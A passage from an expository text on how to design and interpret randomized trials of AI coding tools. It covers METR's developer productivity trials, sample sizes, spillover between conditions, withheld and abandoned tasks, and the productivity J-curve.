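Many of these problems come from the choice of task, and researchers can reduce them by including tasks of several types and lengths in one trial. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (2025) tested several types of task with administrators who manage the rules for logging in to company systems. At equal accuracy, an AI agent cut their time by 43% overall, but by 60% on a task that involved merging rules. Accuracy rose by 48% on average and by more than 200% on a task that involved finding missing rules. Testing only one of these tasks would have given a misleading idea of how useful the agent was. Varying the length would be just as informative. If the speedup shrinks steadily between half-hour and day-long tasks, the short-task figure probably doesn't apply to a month's work.

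Researchers can also draw tasks at random from a team's real backlog (its list of work still to be done), so that they can't favour neat problems with clear solutions. Timing should end when a reviewer who doesn't know who used AI accepts the work. METR's review is a model for this, including its use of human-written code to measure how strict the reviewers are. In the robotics trial, the team lead judged whether each solution worked and followed the company's programming standards. For a debugging task, the lead counted how many of eight planted errors each developer had fixed.

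These improvements make trials on set tasks take more of the participants' time. If each of Google's 96 engineers had worked on a day-long task, the trial would have used 96 days of engineers' time, not counting code review. Most participants would also still be working on unfamiliar code, because usually only one or two of ten engineers given the same backlog task know that part of the code well. To study people on code they know well, researchers generally have to let each person work on different tasks.

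## Trials on participants' own work

Participants' own tasks vary in size and difficulty, so a trial needs many of them. Researchers can randomize AI access by task, person, team or period.

| Unit of randomization | What researchers compare | Example of a leak between conditions | What precision mostly depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The same people's tasks with and without AI | A developer learns something from AI and uses it on a no-AI task | Number of tasks |
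| Person | People with AI and people without it | Someone without AI has to review a colleague's AI-written code | Number of people |
| Team | Teams with AI and teams without it | Two teams change the same code | Number of teams |
| Period | The same team's weeks with and without AI | Code written with AI one week needs fixing the next | Number of periods |

### METR's early-2025 trial

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) randomized tasks. They looked for active contributors to large open-source projects through professional networks, Reddit and GitHub profiles. Fifty-one developers filled in a form, and the results cover 16 of them. These 16 had worked on their projects for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and included the machine learning library scikit-learn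 and a Haskell compiler. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

Each developer listed bugs to fix, features to add and other jobs they wanted to do anyway, splitting large jobs into pieces of two hours or less where they could. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then simulated a coin toss for each task. AI therefore couldn't change which tasks were on the list, although it could change how much a developer did on each one. The researchers used a slightly different procedure for 25 early tasks, but leaving those out barely changes the result.

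On AI tasks, developers could use any AI tools or none. They mostly used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could not use generative AI on the other tasks. When they finished a task, they submitted the code for review, made any changes the reviewer asked for, and reported their active working time before and after the review. Waiting time didn't count, so an hour of coding, a three-day wait and twenty minutes of corrections would count as 80 minutes.

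The developers completed 136 AI tasks and 110 no-AI tasks, which took two hours on average. The researchers then estimated this equation:

log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast time without AI) + error

AI equals 1 if the developer could use AI on the task and 0 otherwise. Taking logs makes a 19% increase count equally on short and long tasks. The forecast accounts for much of the difference in difficulty between tasks. Developers made it before the coin toss, so the toss can't have influenced it. The estimate of β corresponds to the 19% slowdown, with its interval from 2% to 39%.

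The raw average times differ by 34%, more than the 19% estimate. Becker and colleagues attribute the discrepancy between these figures to chance, which gave the AI group slightly harder tasks. The developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes without AI for those tasks and 106 for the others. Differences in the spread of the equation's errors may also contribute, because the 19% is the change in average time only if that spread is the same with and without AI. If AI occasionally made a task take far longer than expected, average time would rise by more than the equation's estimate.

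The trial measured the effect of allowing AI, which differs a little from the effect of using it. In the screen recordings that the researchers labelled, developers used no AI on about a sixth of the tasks where it was allowed, and used it on 3 of the 54 tasks where it was forbidden. Both behaviours made the two groups of tasks more alike, so the slowdown from using AI was probably somewhat larger than the trial measured.

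### Why AI slowed them down

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for why AI slowed developers down even though they were free not to use it, and found evidence for five. The developers overestimated how much AI was helping, which may be why they kept using it. They also knew their code so well that they had little to gain from AI, and it slowed them more on the kinds of task they had done before. The projects were large and complicated, and AI sometimes made unwanted changes elsewhere in the code. AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions and often spent time reading and testing the ones they rejected. AI also lacked the maintainers' unwritten knowledge, such as which odd-looking line has to stay because older data depends on it.

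These explanations are plausible, but the researchers call the evidence for them speculative. That evidence comes partly from interviews and partly from splitting 246 tasks into small groups.

The trial may also have changed how people worked. Some developers said that taking part led them to overuse AI. Developers also wrote 47% more code per hour of forecast work when they could use AI, although this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.16). If the extra code was useful, productivity fell by less than 19%. However, developers who said that AI led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, although one would expect them to be slowed down more if the extra work caused the slowdown.

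### Objections

One objection is that the developers were inexperienced with the tools. Only 44% had used Cursor before, and the one developer recorded as having more than 50 hours of experience with it worked faster with AI. Becker and colleagues reply that 93% had used language models before, that AI slowed developers who already knew Cursor about as much as the rest, and that excluding each person's first eight AI tasks barely changes the result. After they published, a second developer told them he had used Cursor for more than 100 hours, and AI had slowed him down. Adding his tasks reduces the estimated speedup for experienced users from about 25% to about zero. This reply addresses the worry that people needed a few more days of practice, but two experienced users are far too few to rule out that a year of heavy use would have made a difference.

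Another objection is that the developers knew their projects unusually well. The researchers agree, and say their results are compatible with large speedups on new projects or unfamiliar code. Even in the trial, one developer who had never used Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when someone saves changes to a project) thought AI had saved him three hours. The trial is best read as evidence about maintainers of mature software, whom few other studies cover.

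METR ran the trial partly to learn when AI might greatly speed up AI research, but the result is harder to apply to AI companies. Their staff probably know better than most people what AI can and can't do. Many of them may also be new to a large shared codebase, which AI can help them navigate. Research scripts often have to work only once, while open-source maintainers have to meet strict standards for style, tests and documentation. On the other hand, at least 40 of the trial's 246 tasks came from machine learning libraries, and AI companies' code also depends on knowledge nobody has written down.

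The average effect can mislead if a few people produce most of the important advances, because AI's effect on those few could matter more than its effect on everyone else. By the trial's estimates, AI slowed three quarters of the developers, but each developer's estimate rests on about 15 tasks and is very noisy. The result is a good reason not to assume that a capable tool will make experts faster, but it is weak evidence about how much today's agents speed up research inside an AI company.

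### Offering AI to people at three companies

Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, analysed trials that Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer ran in 2022 and 2023 to decide how widely to adopt GitHub Copilot. The companies randomized access for individuals or whole teams. The estimates of AI's effect are now of historical interest, but the trials show what happens when researchers can randomize only who is offered a tool.

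Many people who were offered the tool did not take it up. Microsoft emailed the offer to a randomly chosen half of its 1,746 participants, and only 8.5% of them signed up in the first two weeks. Reminders in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%, but the control group got access that April. At Accenture, where participants had training and encouragement from their managers, just over 60% of the treatment group took up the tool. The manufacturer gave all its developers access in random order within about six weeks.

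Comparing users with non-users would reintroduce a selection effect, since keen or junior developers may be more likely to sign up. Researchers can instead compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't, whether or not they used the tool. This comparison estimates the *intention-to-treat* effect. At Microsoft, before the control group got access, the offer raised the number of pull requests by 3.9% on average. Some developers who got the offer hadn't started using Copilot, so the effect on those who had must have been larger.

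An *instrumental-variable* estimate corrects for this by dividing the effect of the offer by the difference in take-up that the offer caused. The difference at Microsoft averaged about 18 percentage points over those months, so the estimated effect of Copilot on its users was 3.9% / 0.18, or about 22%. The division increases the standard error in the same proportion, from 3.8 to 22 percentage points, so the estimate is compatible with a large gain, no effect or a loss.

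The method assumes that the offer affects output only by getting people to use the tool. If encouragement from Accenture's managers also made people work harder, the estimate would be too high. The estimate also applies only to people who adopt the tool because of the offer. Those who would never use it, or would have used it anyway, might benefit more or less.

Cui and colleagues found that Copilot increased users' weekly pull requests by 26%, with a standard error of 10.3 points, which implies an interval from about 6% to 46%. This main estimate combines the three companies and gives more weight to periods when take-up differed most between the groups. Without the weighting by period, the estimate falls to 19% with a standard error of 15 points, and the interval includes zero. The weighting is reasonable, but nobody had registered an analysis plan before the trials began. Cui and colleagues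 also report that the main estimate falls to 21% if they include an abandoned trial at Accenture, where layoffs had removed 42% of the participants.

It may seem surprising that 4,867 developers gave such an imprecise answer. Part of the reason is that output varies so much: in 63% of the weeks recorded for Microsoft's developers, the developer completed no pull requests at all. The short period of unequal access mattered too. The manufacturer had more than 60% of the developers, but its results carry only about 6% of the weight in the combined estimate. (A count of pull requests also has problems as a measure of output, since people can split the same work into smaller pieces.)

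### How many observations a trial needs

Suppose researchers randomly assign tasks to an AI or no-AI arm, and the log of the time taken has a residual standard deviation of 0.8 after accounting for forecasts. Tasks would then quite often take more than twice as long as expected. With *n* tasks in each arm, the standard error of the difference in mean log time is 0.8 × √(2/*n*). For 123 tasks per arm, half of METR's 246, this is 0.102. The 95% interval is ±1.96 × 0.102, or about ±20% in time taken.

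Detecting a small effect takes many more tasks. Researchers commonly aim for 80% *power*, meaning that if the effect is real, the trial has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result. The number of tasks needed in each arm is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.8² / (effect in logs)²

For a 5% effect, this gives about 4,000 tasks per arm. At two hours a task and $150 an hour, the two arms together would cost about $2.4 million. Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many tasks, so trials of small effects quickly become unaffordable. Better forecasts reduce the number of tasks needed because they reduce the residual spread. METR's interval implies a residual standard deviation of about 0.6, which would reduce the requirement to about 2,300 tasks per arm.

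Randomizing people rather than tasks requires a larger sample because a fast developer is fast on most of her tasks, and all of them fall in the same arm. With *m* tasks per person and a correlation of ρ between them, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. For 15 tasks and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 14 × 0.3 = 5.2, so the 4,000 tasks per arm become about 21,000, from 1,400 people. When researchers randomize tasks, each person works in both conditions, so differences in speed between people largely cancel out.

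The penalty can be smaller if researchers know beforehand how fast people are. Cui and colleagues compared each developer's output with the same developer's output in other weeks. In METR's trial, differences between developers explained little once the analysis included the forecasts, so the correlation there may have been well below 0.3. At a correlation of 0.05, the factor would be only 1.7.

Randomizing thousands more tasks from the same 16 developers would give a very precise estimate of AI's effect on those developers, but not on other people. Becker and colleagues calculated their main confidence interval by treating tasks as the observations. The interval became somewhat wider when they also allowed for chance variation in which developers took part, which matters because the main interval's lower end is only 2%.

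### Effects that spread to colleagues

Trials that randomize tasks or people assume that AI use in one condition doesn't affect work in the other. This assumption often fails in software development. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 16 people who have run trials of AI, distinguishes two problems. *Contamination* happens when people in the control group use AI themselves. *Spillover* happens when AI affects them indirectly, for example through shared code or advice from colleagues.

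Spillover can occur even within one person's work. A developer in METR's trial learned from Cursor about a test helper function he hadn't known existed. If he later used it on a no-AI task, AI sped up that task too, and the trial understated AI's benefit.

Code review can cause an error in the other direction. Suppose each member of a ten-person team finishes ten pieces of work a week without AI. Five of them get AI and could now finish twelve, but everyone on the team finishes one piece fewer because they have to review the extra code. The AI users finish eleven and their colleagues nine, so a trial that randomizes people would show a gain of 22%. If all ten had AI, there would be twice as much extra reviewing, and everyone would finish ten, the same as without AI. A larger trial of the same kind would only estimate the 22% more precisely. METR's trial also left out reviewers' time, since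 developers recorded only their own.

Randomizing teams solves this problem if people mostly review code within their own team. The manufacturer randomized teams, and so did Microsoft for 1,130 of its participants. But tasks from the same team also resemble each other, so the trial needs a larger sample. If a team has six people who do 15 tasks each, and the correlation is 0.3 between tasks by the same person and 0.1 between tasks by different members, the sample has to be 1 + 14 × 0.3 + 75 × 0.1 = 12.7 times as large as it would be if all tasks were independent.

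If every team works on the same code, even teams are too small a unit to randomize. Researchers can instead randomly choose the weeks in which AI is allowed and forbid it in the others. This compares each team with itself, which removes stable differences between teams. Outcomes of tasks done in the same week are still correlated, because the tasks share that week's deadlines and crises. If a team does 30 tasks a week with a correlation of 0.1 between them, the design effect (the factor by which the correlation increases the variance of the estimate) is 1 + 29 × 0.1 = 3.9.

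| Unit of randomization | Needed per arm to detect a 20% effect | Needed per arm to detect a 5% effect |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 250 tasks | 4,000 tasks |
| Person with 15 tasks | 90 people | 1,400 people |
| Team of six with 90 tasks | 35 teams | 570 teams |
| One team's week with 30 tasks | 33 weeks | 520 weeks |

By these figures, eight teams could detect a 20% effect in about eight weeks by switching AI on and off. But having or lacking AI in one week can affect work in another. People can save awkward tasks for a week when they have AI, and in a no-AI week they may have to repair code that AI wrote earlier. Longer periods reduce this spillover, but they also yield fewer observations and give the AI company more time to change the model. Paskov and colleagues note that researchers may not know about such changes, in which case a trial measures the average effect of several versions of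 the tool.

An expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues recommends randomizing the order in which teams get a new tool, because companies often can't give it to everyone at once. The comparison costs little, and nobody has to give up a tool they already use, which helps because METR has found developers increasingly unwilling to work without AI. But once every team has the tool, there is no control group left. To measure effects that take months to spread through a codebase, the company would have to withhold the tool from some teams for that long.

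## Withheld, changed and unfinished tasks

METR ran into this unwillingness when it repeated its early-2025 trial with newer tools. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes the second trial, which began in August 2025 and produced data on 57 open-source developers, 143 projects and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the first trial, and the other 47 came from a wider range of projects, some of them small or new. METR again randomly selected the tasks on which developers could use AI. Coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex had become more common since the first trial, and METR had cut developers' pay from $150 to $50 an hour.

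| Developers | Change in time when they could use AI | Confidence interval | Speedup factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 returning | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| 47 new | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both intervals are consistent with no effect. AI seems to have helped the new developers less, which is a little odd because some of them worked on the small, young projects where one would expect it to help more. The difference may be due to chance, since there were only ten returning developers.

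METR calls the results an unreliable signal of how much AI helps, mainly because the people and tasks that AI helps most were probably missing. It thinks AI was speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but bases this on conversations with participants. It regards the trial data as very weak evidence of the size of the change.

### Developers and tasks that stayed out

METR quotes some of the developers who were reluctant to do half their work without AI. One who had been in the first trial was torn between helping the research and using AI. A developer who did take part compared working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

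The people who refused were probably those whom AI helps most, but a refusal shows only what someone expects or prefers. Developers in the first trial expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it slowed them down. Some of them also told Becker and colleagues that working with AI took less effort, which is a good reason to keep using it even if it saves no time. The pay cut probably contributed to the refusals too, although METR believes, based on interviews and surveys, that higher expectations of AI mattered more.

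Between 30% and 50% of developers told METR that they had withheld some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but twenty without it. The comparison between the two conditions is still fair, because the submitted tasks are randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. But the result applies only to the kinds of task that developers were willing to submit.

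Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 10 hours without AI. With AI, six of them take 9 hours each and four take 2. All ten take 100 hours without AI and 62 with it, so the true speedup is 1.61x. If she withholds the four tasks that AI speeds up most, the trial includes only the other six, which take 60 hours without AI and 54 with it, and the measured speedup is 1.11x.

The error in the real trial was probably smaller than this, since METR thinks only a minority of developers and tasks were missing. If 40% of developers each withheld a fifth of their tasks, 8% of all tasks would be missing. With the times in the example, the trial would still measure 1.11x, and the true factor would be 1.18x. If the missing tasks would each have taken 20 hours by hand instead of 10, the true factor would be 1.28x. Some of that gap may not be an error, because if the developers would never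 have done the 20-hour jobs without AI, those jobs count towards uplift on new tasks but not on old tasks.

Some developers also said that agents had led them to favour tasks that suit AI. If they submit such tasks to the trial, the estimate will be higher than the uplift on the tasks they used to do. If they do even more of them outside the trial, the estimate will be lower than the uplift on the tasks they do now.

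### Abandoned tasks

Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one developer finished none of their no-AI tasks. This can make the comparison unfair because it removes tasks from only one condition. The size of the error depends on how long the abandoned tasks would have taken without AI. The table uses the ten tasks from the example and is based on the assumption that researchers simply compare average times.

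| What happens to the four tasks that take 2 hours with AI | Factor found if they take 10 hours by hand | Factor found if they take 20 hours by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Developers finish them in both conditions | 1.61x | 2.26x |
| Developers abandon them only in the no-AI condition | 1.61x | 1.61x |
| Developers withhold them from the trial | 1.11x | 1.11x |

Abandonment doesn't bias the estimate in the middle column because the tasks that remain in the no-AI condition take as long by hand as the missing ones. In the last column, people give up on the longest tasks, which makes work without AI look quicker than it is. An equation that adjusts for forecast time, like the one in the first trial, can correct much of this error if people drop tasks they expected to be long, but not if they drop tasks because they turned out harder than expected.

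Becker and colleagues checked whether dropped tasks had biased the first trial and found little sign that they had. Developers who hadn't accidentally dropped any tasks showed a similar slowdown, and the tasks that developers had dropped on purpose showed no obvious bias. In the later trial, METR judged abandonment a less severe problem than refusal and withholding.

### Different work under the same description

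Developers may finish the same task more or less thoroughly depending on whether they have AI, as some participants did with tests and documentation. Suppose a fix takes five hours by hand, without documentation. With AI it takes four, including documentation that would have taken another hour and a half to write by hand. The recorded times give a speedup of 1.25x, but doing all the same work by hand would have taken six and a half hours, so the speedup for equal work is 1.63x. If the developer instead skips tests when she uses AI, the recorded times overstate the speedup.

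Differences in scope and quality could therefore push the estimate either way, so it isn't certain to be a lower bound on AI's true effect, although METR is probably right to treat it as one. (Some developers also had trouble reporting their hours because they did other work while an agent ran.)

### A reanalysis of the data

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside author who writes as TFD used the published data to estimate how much AI's effect varied. TFD started with an equation like the first trial's, which adjusts for forecast time, and found that AI cut task time by 6% across the whole sample.

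TFD then divided the tasks by how much time developers had expected AI to save. AI cut the time by 12% on tasks where they had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. So the forecasts may partly indicate where AI helps most, even though they were too optimistic on average in the first trial. This is weak evidence that withheld tasks would have shown larger savings. TFD chose the one-hour threshold after some experimentation, partly because it tended to produce larger differences, and did not try to estimate the uncertainty in the results.

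To compare developers, TFD fitted a model that estimates a separate effect for each person but pulls each estimate towards the group's average. This helps because each developer contributed only about 14 tasks, which makes individual results very noisy. The average saving in this model was 7%, and the largest for any one developer was 25%.

TFD finally made a rough allowance for the missing work. It assumes that half of all developers and tasks stayed out of the trial, that the missing developers were like the one AI helped most, and that the missing tasks had the extra saving seen on tasks with high forecasts. These assumptions give a time saving of 20%, or a 1.25x speedup. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large speedup and doesn't offer 20% as its best guess. It also warns that no such calculation can truly correct for unobserved tasks.

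Despite those generous assumptions, 20% is not an upper limit, because the missing tasks may be unlike any that people submitted. Suppose AI saves 90% of the time on some tasks, like the one that takes two hours instead of twenty, and 6% on all the others. The overall saving is 14% if the tasks with the 90% saving make up a tenth of the hours the work would take without AI, and 27% if they make up a quarter.

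### Getting people to submit and finish their tasks

METR suggests shorter and more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, to get more people to comply. Giving up AI for a few days is much easier than doing half of one's work by hand for months. But a short trial leaves out long tasks, and people can postpone awkward jobs until it ends. Higher pay may still not persuade the heaviest users of AI to do a long job by hand, and at $150 an hour, a 20-hour job costs $3,000.

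Researchers could measure how pay affects the results by randomly offering developers either $50 or $150 an hour. If the higher rate attracted people and tasks with larger speedups, the difference would indicate the direction and rough size of the bias. METR changed the pay between two trials that also used different AI tools, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of pay.

A trial also doesn't have to forbid AI on half the tasks. If it randomly chose only a tenth of them to be done without AI, developers would give up much less. The trial would then need about 2.8 times as many tasks for the same precision, but that might be worthwhile if it brought back people who had refused to take part.

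Randomizing people instead of tasks removes the incentive to hold back particular tasks, because people assigned to work without AI do so for every task. However, this design needs a larger sample and, as METR points out, worsens selection among developers. A developer who won't do half her work without AI is unlikely to accept an even chance of doing all of it that way.

Researchers could more easily ask developers to list the tasks they hold back, with a forecast for each, and then calculate a range of possible results. In the ten-task example, if AI saves anywhere between nothing and 8 hours on each withheld task, the speedup factor lies between 1.06x and 1.61x. That range is too wide to support many conclusions, but it is less misleading than reporting 1.11x alone. The researchers would depend on the developers to keep the list honestly. In the first trial, about half the tasks were not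 formally recorded in the project, so nobody could have found the missing ones by searching its records.

### Deciding when a task is finished

Becker and colleagues note that some task descriptions in the first trial were much less precise than others, which left developers room to do more or less work. A stricter trial would fix the scope before assignment by stating which behaviour must change and which tests and documents the developer must write. This is hard for bugs whose cause nobody knows yet. A detailed description can also serve as instructions for an agent, so writing one may make AI more useful than it would be in ordinary work.

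Trials also need written rules for when to stop timing a task. A few tasks in the first trial never got through review, so Becker and colleagues used the average correction time for the same condition. Other ways of estimating the missing times gave similar results. This is reasonable for a few tasks that lack only their last step, but not for tasks that people abandoned halfway.

Reviewers who don't know whether the developer used AI can grade the finished work for correctness, tests and documentation. Keeping reviewers unaware may be difficult on a small project, where colleagues recognise each other's code. Reporting the grades next to the times is usually better than using them to adjust the times. AI can affect quality as well as speed, so comparing only work of equal quality may mean comparing easy tasks from one condition with hard tasks from the other.

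Researchers should also count every randomly assigned task, including unfinished ones. They could compare, for instance, the share of tasks finished within two weeks or the median completion time. If developers finish eight of eleven no-AI tasks, and the other three would have taken longer than the median, researchers can still calculate the median but not the average.

Researchers can also calculate how far the missing tasks could change the result. Suppose developers finish all ten of their AI tasks, in 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 hours, but only eight of their ten no-AI tasks, which take 8 hours on average. Comparing the averages, 8 hours and 5 hours, gives a speedup of 1.6x. To compare similar tasks, researchers would need to leave out the two AI tasks that people would have abandoned without AI, but they don't know which two those are. Leaving out the two longest gives 1.94x, and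 leaving out the two shortest gives 1.36x. These limits, known as Lee bounds, assume that having AI never makes anyone abandon a task they would have finished without it. They apply only to tasks that people would finish with or without AI, and they don't account for chance variation.

### Trials in which nobody works without AI

The LessWrong post *we need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes a design that avoids refusal altogether. Researchers estimate how long each task would take a person without AI, then pay engineers to do it with the latest tools. A simple JavaScript interpreter, for example, might take 80 hours by hand. With 50 tasks that take an hour each with AI, testing a new model would cost roughly $10,000. But the time without AI is a guess, and any error in it changes the estimated uplift by the same proportion. If the interpreter would really take 40 hours by hand,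 the estimated uplift for that task is twice the true figure.

Such an error matters much less in a comparison between two models. If one model finishes the interpreter in two hours and a newer one finishes it in one, the newer model is twice as fast whether the job takes 40 hours by hand or 80.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that compares models in this way, although it gives everyone the same task. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a script for fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) run faster. They were randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

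This design deals with most of the problems in the late-2025 trial. Nobody has to give up AI, participants can't withhold tasks, and everyone's success is measured by the script's running time. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei et al., 2026) lists shared libraries of standard tasks among the solutions that researchers are developing. But one optimization task is a narrow sample of research, and probably an easy one for agents to make progress on, since they can measure every change they try.

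The 1.8x speedup is also relative to Opus 4.6, not to working without AI. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast on this task as they would be without AI, Fable 5 would make them about 2.7 times as fast, but the pilot did not measure Opus 4.6's speedup over no AI. METR could track how uplift grows by repeating the comparison for each new model and multiplying the results. Calculating uplift over no AI would require at least one trial in the series to include people working without it.

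## Studies that follow people and firms over time

AI slowed developers down in METR's early-2025 trial but seemed to speed up the ten who returned for a later one. By then they had better models, but they had probably also become more skilled at using AI, and perhaps slower without it. Their projects may also have changed, for instance to include written instructions for agents. A single trial measures the combined effect of these factors at one point in time. Following the same people or firms for longer shows how the effect changes, though it is still hard to tell what caused the change.

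### Learning to use the tools

Becker and colleagues looked for a *learning curve* (improvement with practice) in the early-2025 trial by grouping tasks according to how many hours the developer had already used Cursor, including before the trial. AI slowed developers about as much near the end of their first 50 hours as at the start, and only two people had more than 50 hours of experience.

The programmer and blogger Simon Willison nevertheless suspects that the learning curve explains the slowdown, because most of the developers had never used Cursor before. Nate Rush, who co-wrote the paper, replied that some earlier trials had found speedups among people with no more experience of their tools. Inexperience therefore can't easily explain why this trial found a different result, though Rush accepts that some skills may take hundreds of hours to learn. *On METR's AI Coding RCT* gives more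 weight to a version of the objection from the entrepreneur Emmett Shear, who argued that experience with chatbots is little preparation for a tool like Cursor. If he were right, the developers should have improved quickly in their first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, but there is no sign that they did.

A commenter on that post, who had advised METR on the trial's statistics, pointed out that experienced users should at least avoid being slowed down, since they can choose not to use AI. This seems right in the long run, but people have to notice the slowdown first, and these developers hadn't.

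Learning is also hard to separate from improvements in the tools. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes losing time to correcting the same small style errors in AI-written code. Stored instructions would have prevented many of them, but the participant hadn't got round to writing any, and Cursor later made them easier to write. If that developer is faster today, both practice and the changes to Cursor are part of the reason.

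Longer studies can detect effects that take time to appear. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) tracks one group of developers over 28 months. Most of them didn't use AI at first. Their company then made it mandatory, and by the end AI tools were writing most of their code. The study examines where the extra work ends up, especially in code review. A trial limited to the first few weeks could easily record the faster coding but miss a backlog of unreviewed code that builds up later.

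People also drop out of long studies. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed professional engineers twice, six months apart, and found a modest shift towards checking work. Of the 158 eligible people who answered the first survey, 95 completed both. If engineers who had given up on AI were less likely to answer again, the second survey would make the tools look more useful than they were.

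A comparison group is useful even without random assignment. *Evolving with AI* (2026) used monthly editor logs to compare developers who used AI with developers who didn't. Both groups typed more characters over time, but the number rose faster among AI users. Studying only AI users would have made their whole increase look like an effect of AI, even though non-users also typed more. The difference between the groups may still reflect which developers choose to use AI, and characters typed are an odd measure of productivity when a tool can write the code.

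### The productivity J-curve

Organisations have to learn too, and this takes up working time before it produces anything. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, study general purpose technologies, which many industries can use and which lead to further inventions. To benefit from one, firms have to train people and redesign how they work. Official statistics count the new computers but mostly leave out the training and redesign, so early on the same workers seem to produce less. Once the new processes raise output, the workers and computers seem to have become more productive than they have, because the statistics don't count the training and redesign as inputs. Measured productivity growth is therefore too low at first and too high later, and a graph of the error looks like a J.

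Suppose a research team completes 100 experiments a quarter. An AI tool makes every working hour 10% more productive from the first day. The team also spends 30% of its working hours in the first quarter and 20% in the second on training, writing instructions for agents and setting up automatic checks. This work adds 20 experiments a quarter from the third quarter on.

| Quarter | Time spent on training and new processes | Experiments completed | Measured uplift in output | Uplift after correcting for the investment |
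|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 77 | 0.77x | 1.10x |
| 2 | 20% | 88 | 0.88x | 1.10x |
| 3 | None | 130 | 1.30x | 1.10x |
| 4 | None | 130 | 1.30x | 1.10x |

The last column counts the time spent on training and new processes as 55 experiments of output, and treats the later 20 experiments per quarter as the return on that time. A study of the first half of the year would find a slowdown, while a study of the second half would find a 30% gain. Over the whole year, the team completes 425 experiments instead of 400, a gain of about 6%. The right figure for a manager who wants to know how much the team produces now is 1.30x, but the 55 experiments lost to training and new processes also matter when deciding whether to adopt the tool.

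For growth rates, Brynjolfsson and colleagues derive the size of the error. For a single type of investment it is

true productivity growth − measured growth = *h* × *s* × (growth of investment − growth of capital)

where *h* is the value of hidden investment per dollar of visible investment, including the cost of disruption, and *s* is visible investment as a share of output. If *h* is 3, *s* is 2%, investment grows by 50% a year and capital by 30%, measured growth is too low by 3 × 0.02 × 0.2, or 1.2 percentage points. The error disappears when investment and capital grow at the same rate, and changes sign when investment grows more slowly. This may take a while with AI if each new model makes firms redo part of their training and processes.

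In the published version, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimate that, after correcting for hidden investment related to computer hardware and software, the level of US productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure. They infer hidden investment from how much investors value firms beyond their visible assets, so the correction would be too large if investors were too optimistic about technology firms.

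McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, looked for the same pattern inside firms, using Census Bureau surveys of US manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. A one-standard-deviation increase in their index of AI use was associated with 1.33% lower productivity. An instrumental-variable estimate puts the loss at about 44%, but it applies to businesses whose adoption depended on whether they had AI expertise, and the researchers don't consider it typical. Early adopters that survived tended to grow faster later. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021.

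McElheran and colleagues attribute the early losses to real disruption as well as mismeasurement. For example, stocks of half-finished goods rose, and about half of the productivity loss at older plants came from abandoning management practices that had worked. The size of the early losses is probably a poor guide to the effects of coding agents, though, because the study covers earlier AI in factories and doesn't include the exact year each firm adopted AI.

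Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, suggests that the economy may be on the falling part of the curve, which would help explain why gains in trials have been slow to show up in national statistics. But people could use this explanation to excuse any disappointing result, since a useless tool also lowers productivity while people learn it. To tell a useful tool from a useless one, researchers would need to record how much time goes into training and reorganisation, then check whether output later rises enough to make up for that time.

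### Models and baselines that change

The AI itself can change during a study. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a model had started refusing more requests after an update, and the team could no longer use the earlier version. If everyone gets an update at the same time, the comparison with the control group can still be fair, but the result averages over both versions. Suppose a job takes 60 minutes without AI. Half the participants finish the trial with a model that makes them 1.2 times as fast, then an update raises this to 1.8 for the rest. The average time with AI is just under 42 minutes, a speedup of 1.44x, which matches neither version. If some participants get the update before others, differences between them may also come from the model version.

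Even if nothing changes during a study, the model it tested may be out of date by the time the results appear. The developers in METR's early-2025 trial did most of their tasks in February and March, before Anthropic released Claude 4 Opus or Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the paper came out in July. That is quick for a trial, but developers had already begun to replace the models it tested.

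Users and control groups also change. One of the 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed expected a complete novice to gain little from AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning. Another warned about gradual changes in the baseline that researchers compare results against. If each new study compares the latest model with the tools people already have, four successive gains of 20% would make people more than twice as fast, but no study would report a gain above 20%.

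The practitioners proposed several remedies:

- AI companies could guarantee a fixed model version for the length of a study, label versions clearly, and give researchers secure access to old ones.
- Researchers could measure participants' experience with AI when recruiting them, randomize separately within experienced and inexperienced groups, offer everyone basic training, or adjust for skill afterwards.
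- Studies could state exactly which tools the control group had and which earlier way of working AI replaced, with standard sets of tools for common settings.

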